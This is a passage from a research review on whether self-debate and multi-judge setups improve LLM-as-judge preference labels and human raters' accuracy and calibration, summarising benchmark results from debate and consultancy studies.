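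Ties also affect the score. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most human labels for safety and truthfulness are ties, but model judges choose ties too rarely. Always giving the most common label would score 66.0%, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that, with 68.8%. A self-debate prompt that demands a winner would rule out ties.

### The AlpacaEval results

The most direct evidence comes from Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, whose nine tasks included AlpacaEval, which tests agreement with human preferences. The table shows the scores in percent.

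| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Both sides | Both sides with assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 54.4 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 62.2 | 61.6 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.7 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.2 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6 | 63.6 | 53.8 | 56.7 |
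| Aya 35B | 65.5 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Mean | 59.3 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 |

Plain arguing did better than direct answering for three models and worse for six. That split could easily be chance, and the lower mean comes mostly from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which each dropped nearly 12 points. Without those two, the mean falls only from 58.6% to 58.0%. The results give no reason to expect an improvement, and they suggest that arguing makes some models much worse at matching human preferences.

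Three models have the same score, 57.62%, for plain arguing. This may be a copying error, or all three may have chosen the same position every time. Leaving them out increases the average loss from 3.0 to 3.5 points.

The models may also have had little room to improve. Feng and colleagues cite 66% agreement between people on AlpacaFarm, a related dataset, and GPT-4o mini and Aya 35B already agreed with human preferences about that often when they answered directly.

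One possible reason for the losses is that people often prefer a response for its tone or style, which may be hard for a model to argue about, so it might give too much weight to whatever it can easily put into words. Another is that a model made to argue against a good response will come up with faults that the human raters didn't notice or didn't mind. Chain of thought also took the models through each option but had the same mean as direct answering, so the problem may lie in arguing both sides rather than in reasoning at length.

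### Judges that argue before the verdict

In *CourtEval*, Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025) found that argument did help when a model rated one text at a time. A grader scores the text, a critic attacks the score, a defender attacks the criticism, and the grader scores the text again. The same model plays every role. The researchers compared the model's scores with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rank the summaries in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

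With GPT-4o, a single grader's scores had a correlation of 0.517 with human judgments, compared with 0.592 for an earlier system with a scorer and a devil's advocate and 0.621 for CourtEval. The three systems ranked in the same order with three other models. The correlation also rose from 0.480 to 0.564 for fluency and from 0.584 to 0.752 for how engaging conversational replies were. These gains suggest that argument can help with judging style. But the researchers didn't compare CourtEval with an average of several independent scores, so the extra model calls may explain part of the improvement.

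*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system closer to self-debate, in which GPT-4 Turbo plays all the roles. Three advocates write cases for each response, a judge scores the two sides, and five jurors with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor, read everything and vote. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, this system agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single judge that answered directly. A version with one advocate per response and several rounds reached 86.3%.

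However, most of the gain came from the jury. Without personas, five jurors scored 81.3% and one juror scored 72.5%, the same as the direct judge. The advocates' cases therefore added nothing for the single juror, unless it didn't read them, in which case the test doesn't measure their effect. The system also used 3,050 tokens per comparison, enough for three direct verdicts, but the paper doesn't compare it with a vote of three such verdicts. The reported scores of 80.6% on objective tasks and 80.9% on subjective ones are also hard to reconcile with the overall score of 85.1%, which is well above both.

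Assessing the responses separately has done worse in more recent tests. Li, Peng and Xu tested PRePair, in which the judge analyses each response on its own before comparing the two. Across two small models and four benchmarks, PRePair scored lower than direct comparison in seven of eight cases. On HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 60.1% to 54.8%. The researchers counted unreadable outputs as errors, which may account for some of the losses.

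A critic can also make verdicts less stable. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a critic that was encouraged to disagree challenge a judge's verdict. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places fell from 79.3% to 66.7% after one exchange. The judge also became more likely to change its verdict when the researchers lengthened a response or told it which one most people preferred. Some of this instability may be random, since a longer exchange has more chances to turn out differently.

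### Panels and fixed criteria

Several judges can vote independently or debate first. Feng and colleagues compared both methods by how often the preferred answer changed when the two answers swapped positions. A panel of three weaker models was inconsistent on 11.6% of the easier pairs, compared with 13.3% for its best member. For a panel of stronger models, the inconsistency rate on the harder pairs fell only from 25.0% to 24.5%.

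Debates among copies of one model usually made judgments less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, inconsistency rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. Debate appeared to help only Qwen3-30B on the harder pairs, where inconsistency fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. But elsewhere the paper reports 41.3% for the same model judging those pairs alone, so debate may not have helped there either.

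A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, one that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself, even when the shorter answer was better. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges made fewer errors on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, but this doesn't show that making a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Debate has also lowered accuracy on questions with known answers. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the reference answers and had them mark solutions as correct or incorrect. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and a vote of three added only 0.06 points. Debates among three judges were less accurate in every set-up the researchers tried.

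Adding more judges may not help much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no reliable benefit from expanding panels from three judges to seven. When the judges were copies of one model and most of them shared a mistaken belief, voting preserved the mistake. By contrast, Hu and colleagues prove that, in a mathematical model of judges that revise their answers, debate amplifies correct answers more than a fixed vote does. But measurements by Feng and colleagues and by Laddha and colleagues suggest that real judges often don't behave that way.

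Feng and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the judge write its standards for each question once, before comparing any answers, and then apply them to every pair. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking by 11.0%. The researchers conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. A model could also write its standards before debating itself, which would stop it from praising one message for being brief and the other for being thorough.

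### When people disagree about the answer

Some questions have no answer that most people would accept. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 of them, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist. They gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in different roles:

- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
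- As a judge, it compared two cases of up to 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It could declare a tie.
- In a debate, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

All five models were less neutral when they compared a case for each side than when they answered directly. This setup is almost a self-debate, with one model writing both cases and then choosing. Full debates also reduced neutrality on most kinds of question, although the Llama models became more neutral on some, such as those about ambiguous language. The choice of debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie.

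A judge can pick the better-written case as the winner without agreeing with it. The transcripts suggest that the judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. When they scored each case separately, they often gave two well-argued cases the same score. But they also showed preferences about the questions themselves. In moral dilemmas, for example, they often favoured saving more lives. On questions with data on how people answered, the more decisive judges were further from the distribution of human answers.

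Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement. Their models were neutral partly because the prompt offered that option. When the prompt didn't offer it, GPT-4o often picked a side.

### Using the verdicts as training labels

If a judge's verdicts become training labels, its reasons for choosing a side matter less than how regularly it chooses that side. Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. A common formula converts the scores of two responses, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

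P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If 70% of the administrators' labels favour brief messages and 30% favour more detailed ones, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If a model judge chooses the brief message every time, no finite difference fits best, and the gap can keep growing throughout training. A reward model trained on the judge's choices would then push the agent towards brief messages much harder than one trained on the administrators' labels.

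The loss occurs when the judge turns a divided opinion into a single winner, so better arguments wouldn't fix it. Allowing ties and recording each response's share of the verdicts would help. If several models judge, they should vote before any discussion, since *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate erases the disagreement in a panel. Developers would also need to compare the verdicts with some human ratings, because the share of a model's verdicts that favor a response can differ from the share of people who prefer it.

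Training a model on its own verdicts adds another risk. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that models rewarded for moral arguments they judge themselves become "decisive but pliable". The disk agent could use self-debate to check whether each message mentions the investigation, but the administrators would have to say how much detail they want.

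## Human raters: accuracy and confidence after reading both sides

Reading the agent's arguments about the logs can change how often the administrator chooses correctly and how sure the administrator feels. A study needs to measure both, because a persuasive argument for the wrong option could easily raise confidence without improving accuracy.

The Brier score combines them. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence:

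0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Now suppose that after reading both sides, the rater feels 90% sure but is still right 70% of the time:

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

That score is worse than the original 0.21 and no better than saying 50% every time. At 90% confidence, the rater would need to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on 0.21.

### Two cases without replies

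In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a setup close to self-debate, except that people wrote the arguments. Fourteen experienced writers read stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, they wrote a short argument for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with up to three quotations. Neither argument responded to the other. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to pick an answer, with the whole story on the screen.

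About half of the questions had wrong answers that were tempting by two separate measures. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding the quotations raised this to 73.3%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 71.7%. The arguments also lowered accuracy in the two other groups of questions, by 2.8 and 4.6 points. These drops are too small to show that arguments do harm, but the quotations clearly helped more than the arguments.

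People also showed some of model judges' bias toward longer arguments. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers were 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. The writers had a reason to mislead, since they earned five times as much for persuading a worker of a wrong answer as of a right one. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

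The missing replies may have explained the result. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers write counterarguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen raters, chosen for their good results in a pilot, answered once after reading the arguments and again after reading the counterarguments. They had up to five minutes each time and could decline to answer. On other questions, they saw only the story and the quotations.

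The first scoring rule made answering worthwhile for raters who were at least 60% sure. Under that rule, raters who read the arguments were right on 72.8% of questions and wrong on 20.4%, compared with 74.8% and 17.1% without arguments. The counterarguments changed these figures by less than a percentage point. Raters who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right, so their confidence was, if anything, less reliable.

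A stricter rule, which rewarded raters for answering only when they were more than 75% confident, removed most of this difference. Under this rule, raters were wrong on 13.3% of questions after reading the arguments and 13.7% without them. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but Parrish and colleagues suspect that arguments do more harm when little depends on the answer.

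The model judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues did gain from double consultancy, but it couldn't read the story, and the gain was relative to a single consultant. The raters here could look things up, and the researchers compared them with people who had the same quotations.

### Debates in which the sides reply

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, most of them university debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters wrote opening statements separately and then replied to each other for as many rounds as the judge wanted. In consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. GPT-4 replaced the experts in some sessions.

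After each round, the judges stated a probability for each answer. Their final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there scored −1.

| Session | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
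| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate improved both accuracy and calibration. The judges were still overconfident at the top of the scale, where they were right in 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence. The comparison with consultancy is a little uneven, because the consultancy sessions started months after the debates and involved a partly different group of experts.

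With GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. This result is more relevant to self-debate, because GPT-4's debates contained little real rebuttal. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave it 1.6 for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. As a consultant, GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

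The last row of the table shows that judges can usually pick the right answer and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The judges who questioned GPT-4 were right 80% of the time, but their average score was −1.16. A judge with the same accuracy who always said 80% would average −0.72. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the difference, and even allowing for it, the judges' probabilities were hardly more useful than saying 50% every time.

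The replies may have helped judges. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. But they may also have stopped early in many debates they got right, so this is only weak evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters could respond to each other in the second and third. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. After several weeks of practice, 21 raters made 953 judgements.

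The raters were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. They had lower Brier scores with debate than with consultancy, and they tended to be underconfident. In debates without questions from the rater, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same transcripts, it was overconfident.

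These raters were therefore less confident than their accuracy justified, which makes this the best result for debate among the human studies. It's less clear how much the replies contributed, because Khan and colleagues didn't give people a version without them. They did vary the number of rounds for model judges, which were most accurate after one or two.

They also tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge with either the arguments or the quotations removed. It judged best with only quotations and worst with only arguments, because a debater with a false answer can invent a plausible story to support it. If people react the same way, the quotations probably account for much of the benefit, as they did in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment.

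### Raters who already have an opinion

Few people have an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story before they read about it. The administrator may well already have an opinion about old logs, and in that case the arguments have to correct a belief instead of supplying missing information.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. In debates, two copies of the model defended opposite verdicts, tried to counter each other and took questions from the participant. In consultancies, the participant questioned a single copy.

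| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

After a debate, participants were right 70% of the time, and their Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.21 they would have got by always stating 70% confidence. After a consultancy, they were right 60% of the time, and always stating 60% would have scored 0.24, far better than their actual 0.335. Accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of the difference between the two Brier scores. Debate improved the score mainly by making people's confidence match their accuracy better, which accounts for the other 0.07 or so.

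Most of the harm from consultancy occurred among people with mainstream views. They switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Those who were wrong both before and after became more confident in their mistake in both formats, by 20.0 points with consultancy and 9.9 points with debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested newer debaters on less familiar subjects. It covers five experiments with 507 people and ten technologies, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (proposed organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Each person judged only one topic, and the researchers balanced each experiment so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about it. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements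 for three rounds, and each could read the other's arguments from earlier rounds.

Raters' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The size of the gain is somewhat misleading because the debate group started below chance, so dropping their first answers and guessing would also have raised their accuracy to 50%. Judging by the percentages, this group probably had about 92 members, in which case 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

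Results from a second group make it more likely that reading a debate improves accuracy. These people read a debate and then discussed it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. The accuracy of a simple vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and the accuracy of a vote that gave more weight to confident people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

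That result suggests that raters' confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy, and the individual verdicts support this. Of the people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. If that scale is read as a probability, this more confident group was overconfident by at least ten points. The raters in the study by Khan and colleagues were underconfident, perhaps because they had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotations.

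The title's contrast between people and models is also less clear than it sounds. Most of the stronger models already chose correctly about 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, so they had much less to correct. Among the small models, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a sign that it couldn't follow the debate or was easily misled by it.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told models to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. When Sonnet was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. A model told to hold a belief may just be following instructions, so its resistance to changing its answer is not necessarily comparable to a person's.

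### Which kinds of AI assistance help

Models can also help raters without a debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of assistance on a realistic task, checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

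The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people without assistance was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, it was right on only 60.5%, while people were right on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same data, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

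They then gave different parts of the AI rater's report to different groups of about 72 people each. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
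| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the others in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. They were very accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Search results with quoted evidence were the only assistance that clearly improved overall accuracy, and they did not lower it when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

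Jain and colleagues call the last condition in the table "AI Debate", but it is closer to self-debate. One model produced both reports, and neither replied to the other. However, the researchers chose the best report for each verdict from those in which the model had reached that verdict without being assigned it, so some of the cases may have been weak.

The second report removed both the harm a single report did when it was wrong and the benefit when it was right. Raters may have ignored both reports, which together were twice as long as any other form of assistance. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues review similarly found that people who read explanations for both sides trust both wrong and right advice less. The raters also stated their confidence after each verdict, but the researchers didn't analyse those answers. The closest test of a model's self-debate on people therefore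 doesn't show whether it made them justifiably more confident.

Assistance can also stop helping as raters improve. By a later round, practice had raised unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and a full report with a verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate. In a separate test, paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. The best combined result, 91.3%, came from using the AI's confident verdicts together with a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence. Many of those raters had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

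### Preferences have no answer key

All of these studies used questions with a known answer. When the administrator compares a brief message with a detailed one, accuracy and calibration depend on whose preference counts as correct. A stated confidence of 90% could mean a 90% chance that most administrators would agree, or that the same person would make the same choice next week. Researchers would have to choose one of these meanings before they could calculate a Brier score.

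The second meaning sets a fairly low limit on how sure raters should be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If they had said each time that they were 90% sure of making the same choice again, their Brier score would have been worse (about 0.27) than if they had said 68% (0.22). They were more likely to repeat their choice when they had called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

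A rater's first choice may also not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever the context suggests, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

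Arguments for both responses would be part of that context. Someone with no real preference could read that the brief message respects the administrator's time, adopt this as a reason and feel sure of their choice. They might make the same choice three days later because they remember the argument. Researchers can detect such persuasion on a factual question by checking the answer. When raters are stating a preference, higher confidence and consistency could mean either that the arguments helped them work out what they wanted or that the arguments created the preference.

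Raters in a preference task can also read both messages in full, whereas the raters who gained most from debate, in Khan and colleagues' study, couldn't see the story. The preference task is closer to the set-up of Parrish and colleagues, whose raters could search the story and gained nothing from the arguments. Arguments might still help with a fact that the messages don't reveal, for example that the brief message leaves out an open investigation.

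No one seems to have measured how reading arguments for both responses in a preference task changes people's confidence. In a useful test, some raters would read the two responses alone, some would read them with quoted evidence, and some would read them with an argument for each. All of them would choose a response and estimate the chance that most other people would agree with their choice. The researchers would compare those estimates with the choices of a separate group that had seen no arguments. They would also ask the original raters to choose again a few days later, without showing them the arguments.
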